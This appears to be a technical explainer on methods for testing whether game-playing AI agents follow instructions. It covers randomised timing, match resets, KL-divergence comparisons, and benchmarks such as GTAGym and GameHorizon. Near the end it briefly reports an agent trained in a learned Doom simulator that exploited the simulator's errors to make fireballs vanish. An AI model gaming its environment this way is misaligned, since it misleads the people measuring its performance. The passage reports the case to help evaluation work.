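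Agents change activity on their own when they finish a task, get distracted or give up, and this can make them look more responsive to instructions than they are. Tan and colleagues describe Lumine defeating two of the three slimes it was supposed to fight, then abruptly wandering off. If the tester had changed the instruction at that moment, Lumine would have seemed to obey. Testers are likely to intervene at such moments, because it feels natural to give a new instruction when the agent has finished the last one or is stuck.

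Testers can avoid this problem by choosing the times at random before the session begins and leaving the instruction unchanged at some of them, as in the interruption tests described earlier. In this invented example, the agent is first told to reach the boost, and the new instruction is to eat the small shark. The figures show how often it goes after a small shark.

| At the chosen time | Ten seconds before | Ten seconds after |
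|---|---|---|
| Tester changes the instruction | 20% | 50% |
| Tester leaves it unchanged | 20% | 40% |

The new instruction added only 10 percentage points. The before-and-after difference is 30 points, but 20 of those would have come anyway, because the agent often reaches the boost and then looks for something else to do.

Even one short session can be informative if the instructions switch at random enough times. Suppose the tester divides the session into ten periods, five under each instruction, in random order. Each period has ten seconds of blank text and then ten seconds of measurement, so the session takes 200 seconds. There are 252 possible orders, so if the agent ignores text, the chance that the actual order produces the largest difference between the two instructions, in either direction, is 2/252, or 0.8%.

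The sequential tasks in *SIMA 2* are a good test of whether the agent can carry out a series of requests. But they can't show whether the agent is responding to the new text or just tends to move on after finishing a task, unless the tester also varies the next instruction.

An agent may also have learnt to change activity whenever the text changes, regardless of its meaning. Lumine's training makes this a realistic concern. Tan and colleagues found that the agent struggled to break off what it was doing, so they built its instruction data from four-second clips around moments when a player switched activities. In those clips, an instruction nearly always accompanies a switch. A tester can check whether an agent reacts to any change in text by sometimes replacing the instruction with a paraphrase. An agent that follows the content should carry on with the same task.

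### Returning to a similar place

The remaining option is an approximate reset, in which a script or a person recreates the start as closely as the game allows. Yu (2026), in *LOLPlay*, does this for League of Legends by launching a new private match for every attempt. The script works through the game's own client software:

1. It creates the match and adds computer-controlled players, called bots, where the task needs them.
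2. It selects the agent's character and equipment settings, then waits for the match to begin.
3. It checks the character, the map, the list of players and any conditions that the task depends on, such as the player's level and inventory.
4. It starts the clock and hands control to the agent.

The 36 tasks avoid the problem of other human players by excluding them. Twenty-six tasks have no opposing or allied characters, and the other ten use bots at beginner difficulty. The results therefore apply to a simpler game than the one people play online.

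Yu gives each character a single task, so the benchmark doesn't compare different instructions from the same starting state. A tester could easily adapt it to do so, because every match begins beside a shop and the scoring program already reads the player's inventory. The tester could launch the same match repeatedly and ask each time for one of two equally priced starting items. Instructions this simple make sense because the best model completed only 25% of the benchmark's tasks, and no model completed any that involved capturing map objectives.

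In Yu's scores, a failed launch counts as a failed attempt. When comparing instructions, it is better to discard the launch and try again. This can't favour either instruction as long as the tester draws the instruction after the checks.

In an open world, the script has to bring the player back to the right spot, and replaying recorded key presses isn't reliable enough. When Tan and colleagues replayed recorded input in Genshin Impact, the replay usually matched the original for a few seconds. It drifted after more than ten seconds, or during large camera turns, because the game makes small random adjustments, such as moving the camera to avoid an obstacle. A script that teleports to a fixed travel point near the scene and then walks a short distance should do better, particularly if it corrects its position using what is on the screen.

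A person can also walk the player back by hand. That person shouldn't know which instruction comes next, because they might unintentionally leave the player facing the target. The safest order is again to return the player, check the starting state, and then draw the instruction.

The check should cover the player's position, viewing direction, health and inventory, the time of day, and any enemies or characters nearby. The tester should decide in advance how much difference to accept, and can use trials with blank text to set those limits. For example, if turning the player by ten degrees changes which target the agent approaches, the starting directions have to match to within less than ten degrees.

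The agent can use some targets, such as treasure chests, only once. The tester can end each trial when the agent reaches the chest, before the agent opens it, or choose targets that remain available. For example, Lumine's benchmark includes requests to talk to shopkeepers, which a player can do as often as they like.

After the experiment, the tester can look for differences the checks missed. To do this, the tester shows the opening screenshots to someone who doesn't know the instructions. That person studies some labelled examples, then guesses which instruction followed each of the remaining starts. If the starts match, about half the guesses should be right. Getting 27 or more right out of 40 would happen by chance only 2% of the time, and would suggest that the starts differed between the two instructions.

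## Recorded frames, rebuilt games and generated worlds

A tester can also keep the scene the same outside the original game. The tester can show the agent the same recorded footage every time, rebuild the game so that it starts at any chosen point, or use a neural network to generate a playable world from a single screenshot. These methods work even for online games with other human players, but none of them directly shows what the agent would do in the original game.

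### The same frames with different text

To test an agent on recorded frames, the tester shows it the same gameplay clip twice, with a different instruction each time, and compares the probabilities the agent assigns to its next action. Because the tester reads these probabilities directly, they don't need repeated trials to average out the agent's random choices.

The usual measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

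KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) · log₂[P(a) / Q(a)].

P and Q are the action probabilities under the two instructions, and the sum runs over all actions a. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical, and otherwise positive. Suppose a frame from the Doom scene leaves the agent only two actions, turning left towards the shotgun or right towards the door:

| Instruction | Turns left | Turns right |
|---|---|---|
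| "Pick up the shotgun" | 80% | 20% |
| "Proceed to the red-cross door" | 30% | 70% |

The divergence is

0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.7) = 1.13 − 0.36 = 0.77 bits.

Exchanging P and Q gives 0.84 bits, so a tester has to state which instruction came first. The divergence also ignores direction. An agent that did the opposite, turning right 80% of the time for the shotgun and left 70% of the time for the door, would score 0.77 bits too. A tester can detect this by comparing the probability of one relevant action, for example with

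log₂[P(left | "shotgun") / P(left | "door")].

This is 1.42 for the agent in the table and −1.81 for the contrary one.

Abi Raad and colleagues used a simple form of this test for commercial games. They showed SIMA a static image with an instruction to perform a valid action, such as "jump", and checked its immediate response. This gave a useful early signal without loading a game, but it didn't reliably predict success on longer tasks. One likely reason is that an instruction like "go to your ship" can't be carried out with a single key press, as "jump" can. They also found at most a weak relationship between how well an agent predicts recorded human actions and how well it plays, much as DeepMind had found with its Standardised Test Suite.

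### The causality score

Yue and colleagues use KL divergence to test whether Pixels2Play's actions depend on what is on the screen. At twenty frames a second, a player who is holding a key will usually still be holding it in the next frame. A model that receives its past actions as input can therefore predict the next action well by repeating the last one, without using the image.

To measure this, Yue and colleagues replace some of the frames in a recording, leave the recorded actions unchanged and see how much the model's predictions change. Their causality score is

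score = Σ KL( f(o, a) ‖ f(õ, a) ),

where f is the model, o is the original sequence of frames, õ is the altered sequence and a is the sequence of recorded actions. They use 32 clips, divide each into ten equal parts and compare the predictions at the end of each part, so the sum has 320 terms. Each frame has a 50% chance of being swapped for one from a different scene in the same game. A higher score means that the predictions depend more on the frames.

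In the 2025 version of this test, Yue and colleagues found that models that could see their past actions predicted recordings well but played very badly, so they hid those actions from the agent. In the 2026 version, they made past actions visible again, which made movement more human-like. They report that more data and a separate component for decoding actions greatly reduced the copying of past actions. Causality scores generally rose with model and dataset size, except with the smallest dataset.

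The score measures dependence on the picture, not on the text. To test dependence on the text, a tester could adapt the method by keeping the frames and swapping the instruction. Instructions swapped at random would often name objects that aren't in the scene, so the tester should choose ones that are feasible there. The comparison should also come before the recorded player commits to a target. If the player is already turning left, the recorded actions give the agent a reason to continue left regardless of the instruction.

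The frames also have to match what the agent receives during play. Early versions of Pixels2Play looked promising on recordings but often took no action in live games. Yue and colleagues traced this to video compression and to a difference in how their software resized images for training and for play, even though the resized images looked the same to a person.

### Why a changed prediction may not lead to a completed task

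A large divergence shows that the text affects the agent's next action, but reaching the door takes a hundred or more actions. Each new frame in a recording depends on what the human player did, so the agent never has to deal with the results of its own actions. It might turn the right way in every clip and still get stuck on the first obstacle in the game. The divergence could also come from something irrelevant, such as an instruction that makes the agent move the mouse faster.

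A small divergence is just as hard to interpret. Suppose an instruction raises the chance that the agent starts turning towards the door from 1% to 3% at each decision. The divergence is only 0.019 bits, but over 100 decisions, or five seconds of play, the chance of at least one such turn rises from 63% to 95%. The same average could also come from a 200-frame clip in which the text has a strong effect of 0.77 bits on the five frames at a fork and no effect on the other 195. It is therefore better to report the divergence for each frame than a single average.

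### GameHorizon's offline and online tests

In *GameHorizon Suite*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that combines tests on recordings with live play. They recorded 5,000 hours of play by 100 experienced players in 21 games, and used a vision-language model to label the recordings with instructions covering a few seconds, a minute or two, and several minutes. The offline part has 5,000 multiple-choice questions. In a typical question, the model being tested sees frames and a short instruction and picks the player's actions from four options.

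The researchers also asked four general-purpose models some of these questions with the text removed. This is a published case of holding the frames constant and changing the text, although it compares an instruction with none and not with a competing one. The average accuracies, based on 200 questions per condition, were:

| Question | Frames only | With short instruction | With all three instructions |
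|---|---|---|---|
| What is the player doing now? | 44.5% | 58.6% | 60.0% |
| What will the player do next? | 34.6% | 34.8% | 41.8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that short instructions help models identify the current action, while longer-term goals help more with planning. The models clearly used the text, but the rise from 44.5% to 58.6% is weak evidence that they follow instructions. The labelling model had seen the player's key presses when it wrote the short instructions, so those instructions can nearly state the answer. A model might pick the right option by matching the instruction to the list of actions without looking at the frames. Asking the same questions with the text but no frames would show how often this happens.

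For any of these questions where all four options are feasible, a tester could write a competing instruction for each option and check whether the model's answer changes with the instruction.

Wang and colleagues also tested three dedicated game agents. These can't answer questions, so the researchers took whichever of the four options was closest to the actions each agent predicted. Pixels2Play scored 24.4%, about the same as guessing. The researchers describe the games as unseen by the agents, but Pixels2Play's training data includes two of the 21, Grand Theft Auto V and Minecraft. The low score could reflect unfamiliar games, a poor match between the agent's actions and the options, or a weak response to the text. It doesn't contradict the Doom result, which came from live play in a game the agent had been trained on.

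The online part takes place in Minecraft, where a program can read the game's state. Its 20 long tasks are made up of 62 shorter ones, such as collecting milk, crafting a cake and putting it on a table. If a model fails a step, the system resets the game to the state that success would have produced, and the model continues from there. This shows which steps a model can't do, whereas an ordinary test would record one failure for the whole task.

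Twelve general-purpose models ranked in the same order online as offline. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, completed 41 of the 62 steps, and the weakest completed one. The researchers chose models from across the range of offline scores, so broad differences in ability could explain the matching order. The result doesn't show that the offline questions can predict how well a person could steer a particular agent.

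The online resets don't yet provide a same-state test, because a model that completes a step continues from wherever it ended up, while one that fails starts the next step from the prepared state.

### GTAGym

Rebuilding a game gives the tester full control over its state. In *GTAGym*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this for tasks from Grand Theft Auto V. They watched walkthrough videos of 75 story missions, split the missions into shorter tasks and recreated 103 of these in Babylon.js, a 3D engine that runs in a web browser. Another 47 tasks involve aiming and shooting at targets in images from the original game.

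Each 3D task has a fixed starting state, an instruction, a turn limit, and rules for success and failure. A program checks these rules against the engine's internal state. To complete a walking task, for example, the player normally has to be standing on the ground within three metres of the destination. The game pauses while the model chooses an action.

The rebuilt version keeps the goals and rules of the missions but not the original city. For driving and walking tasks, the researchers traced the route on the original map and looked for a route with a similar number of turns in their own city. Knowing where a shop is in the real game would therefore not help an agent in the rebuilt version.

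Chen and colleagues tested six models in two versions of the benchmark. One version gives the instruction in the text prompt, while the other shows it only inside the first screenshot, like an objective in a normal game. The best model result was GPT-6-Astra's 70.9%, with the instruction in the screenshot. Three experienced players averaged 89.8%.

All six models did better with the instruction in the screenshot, by 0.9 to 10.0 percentage points. The harness, the software that manages the model's memory and actions, also differed between the two conditions, so the gain may not come from showing the instruction on the screen. The harness for text instructions was a simple program that kept at most ten recent pairs of screenshots and replies, while the one for instructions in the screenshot was OpenAI's Codex software, which kept a longer history and compressed it into summaries.

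Chen and colleagues describe cases where the harness helped and where it hurt. GPT-6-Astra had a record in memory that one way of stopping a motorcycle had failed, and it tried another. Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, correctly identified its goal as reaching a rooftop, but replaced this with a driving goal after its history was compressed. The simple program avoids that particular problem because it always keeps the text instruction.

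Testing two more conditions, text instructions with Codex and screenshot instructions with the simple program, would separate the effects. The simple program deletes old screenshots, so in the second condition it would have to keep the first one, which contains the instruction.

Neither version tests competing instructions, since each task has only one. This would be fairly easy to add, because the software's task generator can fix the starting position and direction while changing the destination. But the game also displays a route to the destination, which an agent could follow without using the instruction. The tester would have to hide the route or show the same two routes under both instructions.

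Chen and colleagues also trained the model Qwen3.8-27B on 50 generated walking tasks, which raised its overall benchmark score from 34.2% to 38.9%. Its success rate on 100 tasks in the original Grand Theft Auto V rose from 15% to 23%. The improvement in the rebuilt game may carry over to the real one, though a difference of eight tasks could also be chance. The scores don't transfer directly to the real game. Before the training, the model completed about 25% of the rebuilt 3D tasks, compared with 15% of the real game's tasks, which were from the same categories but not identical.

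### Hovercraft and Simple-FPS

A purpose-built game can be much simpler. Yue and colleagues made two in the Godot engine to test Pixels2Play. Hovercraft is a race around a fixed track, and Simple-FPS is a shooter on a single map. The researchers control the map and difficulty, and the games measure results automatically. In Simple-FPS, the score is the number of hits on enemies minus the number of hits taken.

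Yue and colleagues ran each of their four models 16 times in each game. The table shows the average and standard deviation for the smallest and largest:

| Parameters | Hovercraft, seconds per loop | Simple-FPS score |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 41.1 ± 8.8 | 25.3 ± 6.5 |
| 1.2 billion | 36.8 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 3.7 |

The 4.3-second gap in Hovercraft has a standard error of about 2.3 seconds, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. The 1.3-point gap in Simple-FPS could easily be due to chance.

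More runs would reduce this kind of noise but not a second kind. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that small changes to the model or its training data could greatly change the results in a single game. A developer who trains a new version and sees a better Hovercraft time therefore can't assume that the new version is better in general. A same-state test largely avoids this problem because it compares one trained model with itself under different instructions. But a tester who wants to claim that a training method makes agents easier to steer would face the problem again and would need to train several models.

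Neither game tests instruction following yet, and a fixed racetrack allows few different instructions. Since the researchers own the code, they could add a fork with a red gate on one side and a blue gate on the other. They would also need recordings of people driving through each gate, so that the agent could train on both routes.

### Worlds generated from an image

A learned simulator, also called a world model, is a neural network trained to generate what the player sees next from the previous frames and the player's actions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can start a simulated world from a text description or initial frames. In principle, a tester could take a screenshot of a Be a Shark match, generate a world from it many times and give the agent a different instruction each time.

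*SIMA 2* tested its agent in a variety of photorealistic Genie 3 worlds and found that the agent could navigate to points of interest, despite having trained only in games and research environments. The assessment was qualitative and didn't compare competing instructions from the same image, so it is evidence that the agent can act in generated worlds but doesn't measure how much the text affects what it does there.

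A starting image also doesn't show what is behind the player or what the other sharks will do next. The simulator has to generate both, and the results may differ each time. As with an imperfect reset, these differences add only noise, provided that the simulator doesn't receive the instruction.

### Do scores in learned simulators match real ones?

Most of the evidence on this comes from robotics. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared eight versions of a robot model in a learned simulator and in the LIBERO simulator, starting from the same 300 initial states. The versions ranked in the same order in both simulators, and their success rates differed between the two by only 2.8 percentage points on average. Another learned simulator in the same study underestimated the success rates of the three best versions by 12 to 18 points.

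The choice of simulator matters elsewhere too. *BWM* (2026) compared success rates in six learned simulators with those in the standard simulator, and found correlations from 0.483 to 0.986. Each correlation is based on only five robot models, so it is imprecise. For example, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.978 runs from about 0.70 to nearly 1.

*RoboWorld* (2026) started eight robot models in simulation from the opening images of real trials, and its scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real-robot leaderboard. But scores in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) were slightly higher than on real robots, and both simulators tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks easier than they were in reality.

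Some of these gaps may come from the judge rather than the simulator, because a generated video has no internal state for a program to check. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) therefore measures how accurately its vision-language model judges what a video shows before using it to score generated trials.

Learned copies of games can be much less reliable in unfamiliar situations. *Twin* (2026) examines an agent that builds a model of each ARC-AGI-3 puzzle game while playing it. Given a frame and an action, the final models predicted the next frame exactly in 98.9% of cases the agent had seen and 70.1% of new ones. They were right in only 16.3% of 98 harder cases that crossed between levels or games. This matters for competing instructions because an unusual request can send the agent into situations that the recordings don't cover.

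A simulator could rank agents perfectly and still be unsuitable for a same-state test, which compares one agent's behavior under different instructions. The studies mostly compare different agents. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) comes closer, because it checks whether changes to the language and other factors affect success rates in a simulator as they do in reality.

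### Simulator errors that mimic or hide a response

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the visual quality of a generated game from whether its rules are correct and whether it keeps track of its state. A simulator can produce a beautiful door that opens at the wrong time or disappears when the player looks away. The effect on a test of instruction following depends on the error:

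| Simulator error | Effect on the test |
|---|---|
| The simulator reads the instruction and generates the requested outcome | An agent that ignores text appears to follow it |
| The door opens before the player reaches it | An attempt counts as a completed task |
| The shotgun disappears when the player looks away | An agent that follows the instruction appears to fail |
| The simulator shows the usual course of play, whatever keys the agent presses | Different actions lead to the same outcome, hiding a response |
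| The red cross on the door is blurred | The agent can't find the target it was asked for |

Only the first error can create a difference between instructions when the agent ignores the text completely. This risk is realistic because some simulators receive the instruction. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), for example, defines a set-up in which the learned simulator gets the task instruction along with the starting image and the robot's actions. A tester should withhold the instruction from the simulator or give the simulator the same neutral text in every trial.

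An agent that trains inside a learned simulator can also come to rely on the simulator's errors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained an agent in a learned version of a Doom scenario. The agent learned to make incoming fireballs vanish, which isn't possible in the real game. An instruction to avoid the fireballs would have seemed easy for this agent to follow. It is safer to test only agents that haven't trained in the simulator.

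Before testing an agent, a person can check the simulator by playing from the starting image. The player should reach the shotgun when walked toward it, reach the door when walked toward it, and reach neither when standing still. If the simulator accepts text, the tester can then replay the key presses for the shotgun while giving the simulator the instruction for the door. If the player ends up at the door, the simulator is following the instruction, so its results can't show whether the agent follows instructions.
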